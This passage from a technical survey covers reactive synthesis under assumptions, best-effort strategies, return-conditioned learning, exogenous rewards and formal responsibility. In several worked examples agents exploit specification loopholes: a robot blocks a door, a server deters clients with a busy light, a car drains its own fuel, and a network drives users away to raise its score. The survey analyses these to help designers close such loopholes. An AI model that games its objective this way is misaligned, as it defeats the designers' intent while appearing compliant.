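Non-conflictingness requires only that the environment have some way to satisfy the assumption. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that this presupposes a "maximally flexible" environment. In their maze, the strategy leaves the other robot free to go to whichever goal is open. But if that robot must first return to its starting corner to recharge, the agent waiting in the middle column blocks its only way back.

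The agent can also deliberately reduce the environment's chances to act. In the door example, the person might try the door at one random step in every 100 and give up if the robot is in the way.

| Robot | Non-conflicting? | Average crossings in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| always waits beside the door | yes | 100 |
| blocks the door for 99 steps in every 100 | yes | 1 |
| blocks the door for 999 steps in every 1,000 | yes | 0.1 |
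| always blocks the door | no | 0 |

The middle two robots are non-conflicting because the person can always wait for the next free step. If the door opens infinitely often, these robots also cross infinitely often, as required. A robot that steps aside only after the person rings the bell in an exact 20-step pattern is also non-conflicting, but someone who does not know the pattern and rings at random has about one chance in a million of getting it right on each attempt.

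Nothing in the algorithms described above favours such robots. The controllers of Ehlers and colleagues, for example, always include the shortest way out of a waiting phase. But suppose each crossing uses battery charge and the robot minimises its consumption among all non-conflicting strategies. Blocking for 999 steps in 1,000 is then better than blocking for 99 in 100, and a longer period is better still. No strategy is best, because the robot can always cross less often. The requirement rules out permanent blocking, but the robot still saves charge by blocking.

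The rewritten assumption, G F(door open ∨ robot in front of the door), works better here. A robot that keeps returning to the front of the door makes this assumption true through its own actions, so it must still make its crossings even if the person never opens the door. The robot can succeed only if it eventually stops blocking the door for good.

| Method | Robot that always blocks | Robot that blocks 99 steps in 100 | Main cost |
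|---|---|---|---|
| Strict implication | allowed | allowed | none beyond ordinary GR(1) synthesis |
| Assumption the person can keep unaided | excluded | excluded | the designer must find every exception |
| Assumption-preserving controller | excluded | allowed | a strong condition on the assumption, if every correct controller is to qualify |
| Non-conflicting strategy | excluded | allowed | about 4 to 27 times the running time in the mazes where blocking was impossible |
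| Cooperative controller | excluded | allowed | about 17 times the running time in the 32 × 32 maze |
| Obliging game | excluded | excluded | no robot qualifies, not even one that always waits beside the door |

Even the rewritten assumption lets the robot block the door for the first million steps, because a liveness guarantee has no deadline. Adding a deadline to the guarantee would require a matching deadline for the person that doesn't count the time the robot spends in front of the door. Otherwise the robot could again make the person miss their deadline first.

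## What to require when success cannot be guaranteed

A robot waiting beside a door cannot guarantee that it will cross, because the person may never open it. The designer can assume that the door will open, or can drop that assumption and compare the robot's result with what was achievable given what the person did. Under the second approach, failing to cross doesn't count against the robot when no robot could have crossed, so the designer needs to know whether the robot can help make crossing impossible.

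### Dominant, best-effort and good-enough strategies

An *environment strategy* gives the next input for every history, so it can react to the agent's earlier outputs. For an agent strategy s, let W(s) be the set of environment strategies against which s meets its goal. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, in *Reactive Synthesis of Dominant Strategies*, define three kinds of strategy:

- s is *enforcing* if W(s) contains every environment strategy, as realizability requires.
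- s is *dominant* if W(s) contains W(t) for every other strategy t. It succeeds against every environment against which some strategy would succeed.
- s is *best-effort* if no strategy t succeeds against everything in W(s) and something more.

Almagor and Kupferman compare strategies on input sequences instead. They call an input sequence *hopeful* if some output sequence would satisfy the specification together with it, and a strategy *good-enough* if it succeeds on every hopeful input sequence. For example, no server can guarantee G F(request ∧ grant) ∧ G F(¬request ∧ ¬grant), because clients might stop sending requests or never pause. But a server that grants exactly when there is a request is good-enough. A fixed input sequence is an environment strategy that ignores the agent, so a good-enough strategy is one that is dominant against environments that do not react.

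A small game shows how the three differ. A robot chooses where to wait, and a person then decides how long to hold the door open. If the robot waits around the corner, it needs more time to get through.

| Robot waits | Held open for long | Held open briefly | Kept shut | Dominant? | Good-enough? | Best-effort? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beside the door | crosses | crosses | fails | no | yes | yes |
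| round the corner | crosses | fails | fails | no | no | yes |
| in front of the door | fails | fails | fails | no | no | no |

The person's choice may depend on where the robot is. With three possible responses to a robot beside the door and three to one round the corner, there are nine combinations. Waiting beside the door succeeds in six of them and waiting round the corner in three. The corner is the better place in only one combination, where the person holds the door open for long if the robot is round the corner but keeps it shut if the robot is beside the door. Because of this case, neither place is dominant and both are best-effort. If the person ignores the robot, waiting beside the door is always at least as good.

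When the designer places no restrictions on the environment, every dominant strategy is good-enough and every good-enough strategy is best-effort. To prove the second part, suppose s is good-enough and some environment defeats s but not t. Let x be the inputs that s receives from it and x′ the inputs that t receives. These agree until s and t first act differently. Since s failed on x, x is not hopeful, while t's success shows that x′ is hopeful, so s would succeed on x′. Another environment can continue with x′ if the agent acts like s and with x if it acts like t. It lets s succeed and defeats t, so t does not do at least as well as s everywhere. ∎

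### Which of these strategies exist

Best-effort strategies always exist. According to *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025), such a strategy enforces the goal from any point where it can. Where it cannot enforce the goal, it still succeeds if the environment cooperates. Once success is impossible, it may take any legal action.

Good-enough and dominant strategies may not exist. For the server whose first grant had to match the next request, each strategy succeeds for one value of that request, so every strategy is best-effort, but none is good-enough or dominant.

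Dominant strategies also leave the agent little choice. Aminof and colleagues prove that one exists only if, whenever success is possible but not yet assured, at most one next move keeps it possible. If two moves do, there is an environment in which one succeeds and the other fails. This condition matters even in their own example. A vacuum robot cleans one of two rooms at each step and must clean any room in the step when it gets dirty. They call it dominant to clean room A if it is dirty and room B otherwise. This rule is good-enough, but it can fail where another choice would have succeeded. Suppose neither room is dirty at first, so the robot cleans B, and the environment then dirties both rooms if the robot cleaned B but neither if it cleaned A. The rule fails, although cleaning A would have succeeded. It is dominant only with a further restriction, such as that at least one room gets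 dirty at every step.

For goals in temporal logic, all three synthesis problems take doubly exponential time in the worst case, as ordinary synthesis does. The complexity can be lower if the goal is already given as a deterministic parity automaton, a machine that reads infinite histories and ranks its states by priority. *The 2-Token Theorem* (2025) shows that deciding whether a good-enough strategy exists then takes polynomial time for any fixed number of priorities, and polynomial space in general.

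Aminof and colleagues recommend always searching for a best-effort strategy, because the result will be enforcing or dominant whenever such a strategy exists. This shortcut does not work for good-enough strategies. In the door game, the search could return the strategy of the robot round the corner.

### Excuses the agent can manufacture

Good-enough synthesis for a specification ψ is the same as ordinary synthesis for

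(∃O ψ) → ψ,

where ∃O ψ means that some outputs would have satisfied ψ with the inputs received. This resembles "assumption implies guarantee", but the assumption here depends only on inputs. A server that never grants therefore fails the test if requests are all the goal needs from clients. It would fail on a sequence in which a client keeps asking anyway, even if its real clients would give up.

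The server can still influence which sequence it receives. Suppose the goal is G F(request ∧ grant), and the server has a "busy" light that the goal does not mention. Two servers grant every request immediately, but one always keeps the light on.

| Client | Light off | Light on |
|---|---|---|
| keeps sending requests | succeeds | succeeds |
| sends requests only if the light is off | succeeds | fails |
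| sends requests only if the light is on | fails | succeeds |
| never sends requests | fails | fails |

Both servers are good-enough because they do equally well on every fixed sequence of requests. But if the light deters the actual client, no requests arrive, and no server could have met the goal on that input. The server with the light on is then excused for a failure it caused. If each grant lowers a server's score, this server also scores better than the one with the light off.

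Dominance closes this loophole by comparing strategies against the same client, including what that client would have done with the light off. Some server succeeds against the client that the light deters, so a dominant server must also succeed against it. However, neither server is dominant if the possible clients include one that sends requests only when the light is on, and both are then best-effort. If the designer rules out that client, the server with the light off becomes dominant and the server with the light on is no longer best-effort. So besides modelling a reactive environment, the designer has to specify which reactions are plausible.

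An agent can also create an excuse by waiting. In *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness (Full Version)*, Finkbeiner and Passing (2022) consider two components that share the goal that each eventually sends a message. For either component, waiting to send until the other's message arrives is good-enough, because if that message never arrives, no strategy could have met the goal. Finkbeiner and Passing call such strategies dominant, but compare them only on fixed input sequences. If both components wait, they get stuck like the two systems that waited for each other's numbers, and each has an excuse. Waiting is also best-effort against reactive environments, since the other component might send only if it has received nothing.

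Finkbeiner and Passing's remedy, *delay-dominance*, also compares how quickly strategies make progress. An automaton tracks the goal and marks each step at which the component is still behind. Strategy s delay-dominates t if, whenever s is behind, t is behind at that step or later. A component that waits stays behind for one step longer than one that sends immediately, so waiting is not delay-dominant. Delay-dominant strategies can be combined safely if the automaton meets a technical condition, but finding them still takes doubly exponential time. Some realizable specifications have no delay-dominant strategy, although Finkbeiner and Passing report that this is rare in practice.

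Delay-dominance does not rule out the busy light, because it still compares strategies on the same inputs, and both servers grant equally fast on those inputs.

The choice of environment model also matters when success comes in degrees. *Reactive Synthesis Without Regret* (Hunter, Pérez and Raskin, 2015) defines an agent's *regret* as the largest gap, across all allowed environment strategies, between the best payoff the agent could have got against that strategy and the payoff it gets. In the paper's example, the agent repeatedly chooses between two routes. On the left, the environment either keeps sending it back, for an average payoff of 0, or lets it through to a payoff of 2. On the right, the corresponding payoffs are ½ and 1.

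| What the environment may use | Agent strategy with least regret | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| any strategy | always go left | 1 |
| a strategy without memory | try left once, then go right if sent back | 0 |
| a fixed sequence | always go left | ½ |

If the environment can use any strategy, it might send the agent back on the left even though it would have let the agent through on the right, for a regret of 1. If the environment follows a fixed sequence, any sequence that always sends the agent back on the left also does so on the right, so the regret is only ½. Hunter and colleagues recommend fixed sequences for disturbances that do not depend on the system's behaviour. That would fit wind, but not clients who can see a busy light.

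### One aircraft too many

A designer who keeps an explicit assumption has to decide what the agent must still do when the assumption fails. Under "assumption implies guarantee", the flight controller specified for fewer than 100 aircraft has no requirements to meet once there are 100.

Bloem and colleagues propose two further duties. "Don't be lazy" means meeting the guarantees as well as possible even when the assumption fails. If the controller can still handle all the aircraft, it should do so; otherwise, ignoring the extra aircraft or responding more slowly is better than serving none. "Never give up" applies when the controller cannot ensure success. It might fail only if every aircraft signals an emergency at once, which is unlikely, so it should keep trying.

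One way to encode the duty not to be lazy is to give a controller 2 points if it keeps the guarantee, whether or not the assumption holds, 1 if the guarantee and the assumption are both broken, and 0 if only the guarantee is broken. A controller that can serve everyone then scores highest by doing so. But a controller that might fail with 99 aircraft can still gain by attracting more, because it gets at least 1 point once the assumption is broken.

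A designer can also split the guarantee, as Almagor and Kupferman do, into a strong part, which the agent must ensure in every environment, and a weak part, which it must achieve only on hopeful inputs. For the flight controller, the strong part could be keeping aircraft apart, and the weak part could be landing them all on time. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of objectives that the agent may not be able to guarantee together. One of its methods commits in advance to a largest set that the agent can guarantee. Its other methods maximise what the agent has achieved by the end, and can take on stronger guarantees when an opportunity arises.

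### Counting failures

Some methods specify how many faults an agent must tolerate. In *Rapid Recovery for Systems with Scarce Faults*, Huang, Schewe and colleagues (2012) call a system *k-resilient* if it can recover from blocks of up to k faults infinitely often, provided it has time to recover between blocks. Their algorithm finds the k-resilient states by starting with all non-error states and repeatedly removing those from which the controller cannot stay within the remaining set, or return to it after up to k faults.

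The paper illustrates the benefit with an aircraft that operates for 20 hours, has a component failure every 10 hours on average and needs 36 seconds for each repair.

| k | Chance of more than k failures in total | Chance of more than k failures in one block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.0000002% |

Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu adapted the idea to GR(1), treating violations of safety assumptions as the faults. An agent that forces one violation must still meet its guarantees. To be released from them, it would have to force more than k violations before it recovers. But the original definition sets no deadline for recovery, so a slow agent lets more faults fall within one block.

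Designers cannot count violations of liveness assumptions in this way, because no finite history shows that one has failed. In *Robustness in the Presence of Liveness*, Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues instead compare the number of broken assumptions with the number of broken guarantees. In their example, five philosophers sit round a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two to eat. A scheduler must eventually feed everyone who is hungry and may not interrupt a hungry philosopher who is eating. Its assumption is that everyone who eats eventually becomes full.

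Suppose one of the five philosophers never finishes eating. If the scheduler feeds one person at a time, the other four starve. If it feeds two at a time and waits for both to finish, three starve. If it replaces each eater as soon as they finish, only the stuck philosopher's two neighbours starve. All three schedulers satisfy the original implication, but a designer can rule out the first two by requiring that one broken assumption lead to at most two broken guarantees. A scheduler that could break an assumption by keeping a philosopher hungry would still be allowed to break guarantees, but no more than two.

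### Partial credit

*Quantitative Assume Guarantee Synthesis* replaces yes-or-no conditions with values between 0 and 1. If A measures how well the assumption holds and G measures how well the agent meets its guarantee, the implication from assumption to guarantee becomes max(1 − A, G). The ratio G/A is an alternative score.

In the paper's example, A is the fuel in a car's tank and G is the distance it drives. Suppose a full tank is just enough for the maximum distance. Under the implication, the car can guarantee a score of only ½, because the tank might be half full. A car with more fuel can still achieve that score by driving half the maximum distance. Under the ratio, it scores higher if it drives further. The two scores also differ in how they handle a car that can drain its own tank.

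| Fuel when the car sets off (A) | Distance (G) | max(1 − A, G) | G/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.4, after draining half | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.1, after draining most | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Under the implication, draining most of the fuel scores higher than driving as far as possible. Under the ratio, draining scores no higher than driving the full distance, but it improves the score of a car that would otherwise stop early.

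The paper also suggests scoring a broken assumption 0.9 and a kept guarantee 1, to encourage agents to meet their guarantees. This works for a server that can grant every request without help, since serving always scores 1 and blocking scores 0.9. It does not work for a robot that needs somebody to open a door. In synthesis, a strategy's value is its worst-case score, and a robot that waits beside the door scores 0.9 if the person never opens it, which is no better than the worst case for a robot that blocks the door.

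### Changing the assumption after it fails

Designers can also revise a specification once they observe a violation. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) uses the example of an arbiter that gives two devices access to a shared bus. The arbiter must eventually grant every request, never grant both devices access at once, and grant nothing while a third party has locked the bus. The designer assumed the bus would never be locked, but during operation it was.

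An earlier repair method dropped both this assumption and the ban on granting access to a locked bus, so the new arbiter could ignore the lock. Georgescu and colleagues weakened the assumption to "the bus is unlocked again and again", which kept every guarantee. In their case studies, they found adaptations that preserved all the original guarantees.

They also describe another assumption, "whenever the arbiter grants access, the bus is unlocked", as a way to keep every guarantee. But this assumption depends on the arbiter's own output. Suppose the arbiter sees the lock before it decides, and the third party locks the bus forever while a request is waiting. If the arbiter grants nothing, the assumption holds but the request goes unanswered. The arbiter can satisfy the implication only by granting access to the locked bus, which breaks the assumption. By contrast, the assumption that the bus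 is unlocked again and again can be broken only by the third party.

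## Outcomes decided by chance

A strategy that must succeed against every environment has to work even when chance outcomes are as bad as possible. If the environment chooses its inputs at random with fixed probabilities, a designer can instead compare actions by their average results. An agent that learns from past results then has to separate the effects of its actions from the effects of chance.

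### A lottery that looks like skill

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 1. Action B gives a reward of 10 with probability 1/20 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.5.

The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards. *Return-conditioned learning* uses records of past episodes to train a model to predict which action the recorded agent took, given the situation and the return that followed. A user then specifies a high return, and the agent takes the action the model predicts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Decision Transformer of 2021, which does this with the kind of network that also generates text.

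Suppose the records contain 1,000 episodes of each action, and B pays out exactly as often as expected.

| Return requested | Episodes with A | Episodes with B | Learned choice | Actual average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 50 | always B | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | always A | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 950 | always B | 0.5 |

An agent asked for a return of 10 earns half as much as one asked for 1. More data would not help, because only action B can produce a return of 10.

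A strategy can fall short of even a modest target return if it imitates episodes that reached the target by luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game with a safe action that always returns 1 and two gambles, one of which sometimes returns 1 but averages −2.5. Among recorded episodes with a return of 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used this gamble. A strategy that imitates these episodes averages 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 = −0.17.

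Selecting episodes by their return selects both the actions and the random draws, but the agent can repeat only the actions. The early synthesis programs built from a single satisfying history had the same flaw, because they relied on inputs they could not choose. The agent does not manipulate anything in either case. It cannot influence the random draws, so mistaking luck for skill only makes it choose badly.

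Paster and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks, such as simulated walking robots and Atari games, involve little or no chance, which hid this problem. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022 that return-conditioned learning finds the best strategy only under strong assumptions, including that the environment is nearly deterministic.

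### The dichotomy of control

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) replaces the return with a learned summary z of each episode. The summary may contain information about the agent's actions, but not about the results of the environment's random draws.

Let hₜ be the history up to step t, including the current state sₜ, and let aₜ and rₜ be the action and reward at that step. The method chooses the summary and the strategy π together to minimise the average of

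Σₜ −log π(aₜ | hₜ, z)

subject, at every step, to

MI(rₜ; z | hₜ, aₜ) = 0 and MI(sₜ₊₁; z | hₜ, aₜ) = 0.

The first expression is small if the strategy, given z, predicts the recorded actions well. MI is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The two constraints therefore require that z not help predict the reward or the next state once the history and the action are known.

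For the lottery, z could record three things.

| What z records | Information about B's reward | Allowed? | Predicts the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the return | 0.29 bits | no | yes |
| the action | 0 | yes | yes |
| nothing | 0 | yes | no |

The constraints rule out the first option, and the prediction term favours the second over the third. The method also learns a value V(z), the average return of the recorded episodes with summary z. Before acting, the agent samples many summaries and follows the one with the highest value. V is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so the agent chooses A.

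In practice, Yang and colleagues turn the constraints into a penalty, using an extra network trained to detect information in z that the constraints forbid. Earlier methods limited all the information z carries about the future. A strong limit also removes information about the agent's own actions, while a weak one allows z to keep information about chance outcomes.

Their main theorem concerns *consistency*, which means that a strategy following z really earns V(z) on average. It holds for every z that occurs in the records, under two assumptions. Rewards and next states must have the same probabilities in the records as in the real environment, and the learning must introduce no errors. The probability of an episode is a product of probabilities for its actions, rewards and next states. The strategy reproduces the first kind. The constraints make the other two the same with z as without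 it, so by the first assumption they match the real environment. Episodes with summary z are therefore exactly as likely in the records as when the agent follows z, and their average returns agree. ∎

The first assumption can fail if the recorded player knew something that the records leave out. For example, a player with tips about winning tickets would make B look better than it is for anyone else. A consistent strategy is also not necessarily optimal. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not solve the problem of combining good parts of different episodes.

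The method also does not prevent manipulation. If a third action rigged the lottery so that it always paid 10, a summary recording that action would satisfy both constraints and have the highest value. The constraints remove information about draws the agent cannot affect, but rigging is the agent's own action, so the summary can still record it.

### Experiments with luck

Yang and colleagues first tested their method on a choice between two arms, one giving a reward of 1 with probability 1 − p and the other with probability p. The better arm made up only a fraction p of the 1,000 recorded choices. With p = 0.1, the better arm was chosen about 100 times and won about 90 of them, while the worse arm was chosen about 900 times and also won about 90. Imitating only the winning choices therefore means choosing each arm half the time, for an average reward of 0.5, although the better arm averages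 0.9. Their method came close to the best achievable average for every p they tried, from 0.1 to 0.5.

They then tested their method on FrozenLake, a grid game in which the agent may slip sideways. They recorded 100 episodes from a trained player and replaced some of its moves with random ones. With 30 per cent random moves, their method and the Decision Transformer did about equally well. With 50 per cent, their method did better at every level of slipperiness. With 70 per cent, the Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation, while their method still learned reasonable strategies. In simulated robot tasks with added noise, their method generally beat the Decision Transformer, with larger gains on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid.

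Paster and colleagues had developed a related method, ESPER, which groups episodes so that a group's label does not help predict the environment's next state. The agent's target is then a group's average return instead of a single episode's return. The table shows each method's best average, out of a maximum of 1. CQL, an established method, estimates the value of each action.

| Task | Return-conditioned | CQL | ESPER |
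|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a number puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

CQL also solves the gambling task, so a learner that averages over the draws can avoid this mistake without a special summary. Yang and colleagues object that ESPER ignores randomness in the rewards themselves and can merge two quite different behaviours that have the same average return.

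*Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024), a survey, describes a more cautious approach that uses separate summaries for the agent and the environment, then picks the agent summary whose worst case is best. This approach also chooses A in the lottery, but it would do so even if B paid 10 half the time.

### Imitating success safely

In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026), Daniel Russo of Columbia Business School showed that imitating successful episodes can be safe if the definition of success matches the objective. Russo scales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each episode a success with probability equal to its scaled return. In the lottery, A counts as a success with probability 1/10 and B with probability 1/20 × 1 = 1/20.

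Suppose the agent starts by choosing each action half the time, for an average of 0.75, and then imitates its successes once.

| Definition of success | Chance of choosing A afterwards | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| a return of 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| at random, with probability return ÷ 10 | 2/3 | 0.83 |
| a return of at least 1 | 20/21 | 0.98 |

With the random labels, Russo proves that imitation never lowers the average, but it may change very little. If two arms succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, one round closes only 1 per cent of the gap between choosing at random and always choosing the better arm. Repeating the procedure helps in the lottery, where the agent chooses A 32 times in 33 after five rounds. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) studies how repeated rounds converge in general, a question Russo had left open.

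Designers use thresholds anyway because, as the third row shows, a well-placed threshold separates the actions more sharply than the random labels do. Russo finds the same pattern with 100 arms. Moderately high thresholds improve the average faster, but very high ones favour arms with poor average results and high variability.

### Rewards the agent does not affect

Chance can also slow down a learner that correctly compares averages. In a mobile phone network, for example, the number of users with a poor connection depends on the network's settings and on how many people are using their phones. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) proposed subtracting the part of the reward that the agent does not affect.

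They divide the state into an *exogenous* part x and an *endogenous* part e. The exogenous part develops by itself:

P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(e′ | e, x, a).

The next value x′ thus depends only on x, not on what the agent does. If the reward is also a sum, r = r_exo(x) + r_end(e, x, a), the first term adds the same expected total to every strategy. Dropping it therefore doesn't change how strategies rank, so any strategy that is best for the second term is best for the whole reward.

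For the agent with the umbrella and no rain machine, suppose a sunny day is worth 5, getting wet is worth −3 and carrying the umbrella is worth −1.

| | Full reward | Without the 5 for sun |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, umbrella | −1 | −1 |
| Rain, no umbrella | −3 | −3 |
| Sun, umbrella | 4 | −1 |
| Sun, no umbrella | 5 | 0 |

Under both rewards, the best strategy is to carry the umbrella only when it rains. The agent still has to see the weather, because the remaining reward depends on it.

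Dropping the exogenous reward does not always make learning easier. To estimate a strategy's value within ε, with at most a probability δ of missing, it is enough to average Var/(δε²) trial runs, where Var is the variance of the return. If X is the exogenous part of the return and E the endogenous part, dropping X lowers this number exactly when

Var(X) > −2 Cov(X, E).

The condition fails if the two parts tend to cancel. Suppose a kiosk earns 5 from ice cream on sunny days, whatever the agent does, and 5 from umbrellas on rainy days if the agent stocks them. An agent that always stocks umbrellas earns 5 every day. Without the ice cream money, its reward is 0 on sunny days and 5 on rainy days, so its average is harder to estimate.

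Dietterich and colleagues tested the method on a simulation built from five days of data on a network of 105 cells. Learners that used only the estimated endogenous reward settled on a strategy after 165 steps. By then, a learner with the full reward had achieved 73 per cent of their improvement, and it took another 90 steps to catch up. In an artificial task where the two parts of the reward tended to cancel, a learner given the true division learned more slowly than one with the full reward, as the condition predicts.

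Later work uses the same division to reduce the amount of experience an agent needs. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, prove that the main term in this amount can depend on the number of exogenous states alone, and that no method can avoid this dependence. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) gives the example of a shop, where demand is exogenous and stock is endogenous. If demand is exogenous, the shop can replay last year's demand to see how a different stocking rule would have done. But if customers stop coming after finding empty shelves, that demand depended on the stocking rule the shop was using.

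### When the division is wrong

A mistaken division can make the agent neglect something it does affect. Suppose a phone network earns 1 per user each day, and good service costs 5 a day. Poor service lowers satisfaction, which later reduces the number of users from 100 to 80.

| Service | Daily reward in the long run | After dropping the income from users |
|---|---|---|
| good | 100 − 5 = 95 | −5 |
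| poor | 80 | 0 |

The full reward is higher for good service. A designer who believes that the number of users is exogenous removes the income from users from the reward, and the agent then prefers poor service.

A test for exogenous variables can easily make this mistake, because today's service does not directly change tomorrow's number of users. One algorithm from Dietterich and colleagues first looks for variables that the action does not predict, then checks whether the action and the endogenous variables together predict them. The second check could detect the effect of satisfaction only if the data include satisfaction. The algorithm also accepts any variable whose measured dependence is below a threshold (0.05 in the experiments), so it can miss weak effects.

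The records must also include the relevant actions. If nobody used the rain machine during data collection, the weather will look exogenous. Dietterich and colleagues leave open how an agent should explore to find the right division.

Removing part of a reward can sometimes be useful even if the agent affects it. If the agent scores better when fewer people have a poor connection, it may raise its score by driving users away. Subtracting the part of the score predicted by the number of users would remove this incentive, but also any incentive to keep users.

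### Judging people by what they control

Employers face a similar problem when they pay for results that depend partly on luck. Accountants have a rule for this, the *controllability principle*, which holds that a person's incentives should depend only on factors that the person can control. The economist Bengt Holmström discusses it in a Nobel lecture. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, models a worker's output as

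x = e + ε,

where e is the worker's effort and ε is everything the worker does not control. The employer sees x but not e. Workers dislike risk, so an employer who ties pay to a noisy measure must pay them more on average to accept it.

Suppose the worker chooses between low and high effort, and let f_L(x) and f_H(x) be the probability densities of output x under each. The best contract pays more for outputs with a higher ratio f_H(x)/f_L(x), because those outputs are stronger evidence of high effort. It can even pay less for a higher output than for a lower one if the higher output is more likely to be due to luck.

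The *informativeness principle*, which Holmström and Steven Shavell published separately in 1979, extends this to other evidence. A further signal y is worth including in the contract if and only if it carries information about the worker's action beyond what x shows, whether or not the worker controls y.

Consider two workers who share a shock c, such as the weather during a harvest:

x₁ = e₁ + c + u₁ and x₂ = e₂ + c + u₂,

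where u₁ and u₂ are each worker's own luck and all three sources of chance are independent. The first worker does not control x₂. But a poor harvest by the second worker suggests bad weather, which helps to explain a poor harvest by the first. The employer can therefore score the first worker by x₁ − b·x₂. An extra unit of effort raises this score by one unit whatever b is, so the best b is the one that leaves the least noise:

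b = Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(u)).

| Score for worker 1 | Noise if Var(c) = 9 and Var(u) = 1 | Noise if Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 10 | 5 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 2 | 8 |
| x₁ − b·x₂ with the best b | 1.9 (b = 0.9) | 4.8 (b = 0.2) |

Suppose both workers normally produce 10, but this year the first produces 7 and the second 6. In the first case in the table, given the second worker's shortfall of 4, the first worker's expected shortfall is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The first worker fell short by only 3, which is slightly better than expected, although the 7 by itself looks like a lack of effort.

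This adjustment uses the second worker's output only to interpret the first worker's, and b falls to zero if the two share no shock. It doesn't reward the first worker for the second worker's output or for the weather. A bonus for good weather would add risk without giving the worker any reason to try harder. In Holmström's view, the controllability principle, properly understood, means that pay should depend on the most informative measure of performance, even if that measure includes things the worker doesn't control.

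Some variables that an agent does not control carry no information about its actions. In Holmström's example, a householder can take precautions against a break-in, but they do not affect how much a burglar takes. The householder should therefore pay a fixed amount if a break-in happens, and the insurer should cover the rest of the loss.

### Limits of the informativeness principle

Information about effort is useful only if the employer can act on it. *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2017) shows that an informative signal may be worthless when contracts are constrained. For example, if a worker already receives the legal minimum, further bad news cannot lower their pay. Chaigneau and Edmans (2014) find that filtering out luck can also weaken incentives, because an executive who can reach a target only with both effort and good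 luck has no reason to try once luck is filtered out. They offer this as a possible justification for paying executives partly for luck.

Filtering can also distort decisions about how to respond to an uncontrolled variable. Oil executives do not set the price of oil, but they decide how much to invest at each price. Holmström advises against removing the whole effect of the price from their pay, because this would distort those investments. Profit depends on the price and the investment together, so the effect of the price is not a separate term in a sum, as an exogenous reward must be.

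Adjusting for the second worker's output works badly if the first worker can influence that output. With b = 0.9, destroying one unit of the second worker's harvest raises the first worker's score by 0.9. The two can also agree to slack, since each score falls by only 0.1 if both produce one unit less. Holmström notes that comparing people who work together can harm cooperation or lead to collusion. An employer who adjusted for rainfall instead would avoid both problems, as long as neither worker could tamper with the rain gauge.

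## Formal definitions of responsibility

Most formal definitions of responsibility build on a test of whether a party could have prevented the outcome. An investigator who knows what each party did and what else it could have done can apply this test directly, whereas an employer who sees only the harvest has to infer the worker's effort from it. The definitions differ partly because "could have prevented" has more than one meaning when other parties also affect the result.

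### Could the agent have prevented it?

The *principle of alternative possibilities* holds that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt formulated the principle in 1969 in order to attack it, but formal work still usually starts from it. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates the principle with two factories beside a river, where 15 kg of pollutant is enough to kill the fish.

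Suppose factory A has 20 kg, factory B has 10 kg, and both dump everything. Only A is responsible, because A could have saved the fish by holding back, while A's 20 kg would have killed them whatever B did. If each factory has 10 kg, either could have saved the fish, so both are responsible. If each has 20 kg and they decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, because the other might dump.

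Jiang and Naumov use a strong reading of "could have prevented", which requires a strategy that prevents the outcome whatever the others do. A weaker reading requires only that a different choice would have prevented the outcome, given what the others did. The readings differ if each factory has 20 kg and only A dumps. A could then have prevented the fish from dying only on the weaker reading, because they would have lived if A had not dumped, but A could not have been sure that B wouldn't dump.

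### Seeing to it that something happens

*Stit logic*, short for "sees to it that", describes what an agent brings about by choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) presents time as a branching tree, in which each complete branch is a possible course of events. An agent usually cannot select a single branch, but each choice rules some branches out. An agent *deliberatively* sees to an outcome if two conditions hold:

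- The outcome occurs on every branch that the agent's choice leaves open (the positive condition).
- The outcome fails on at least one branch that was open before the choice (the negative condition).

Under the negative condition, an agent brings about only what was not already settled. Without this condition, every agent would count as seeing to it that the sun rises.

An agent must choose whether to carry an umbrella before seeing the weather. If it carries one, it stays dry in rain or sun, and without one it might have got wet, so it sees to it that it stays dry in the sense of deliberative stit. Staying dry is not controllable in Garrabrant's sense, however, because the agent cannot ensure that it gets wet. Deliberative stit requires only that another choice left getting wet possible.

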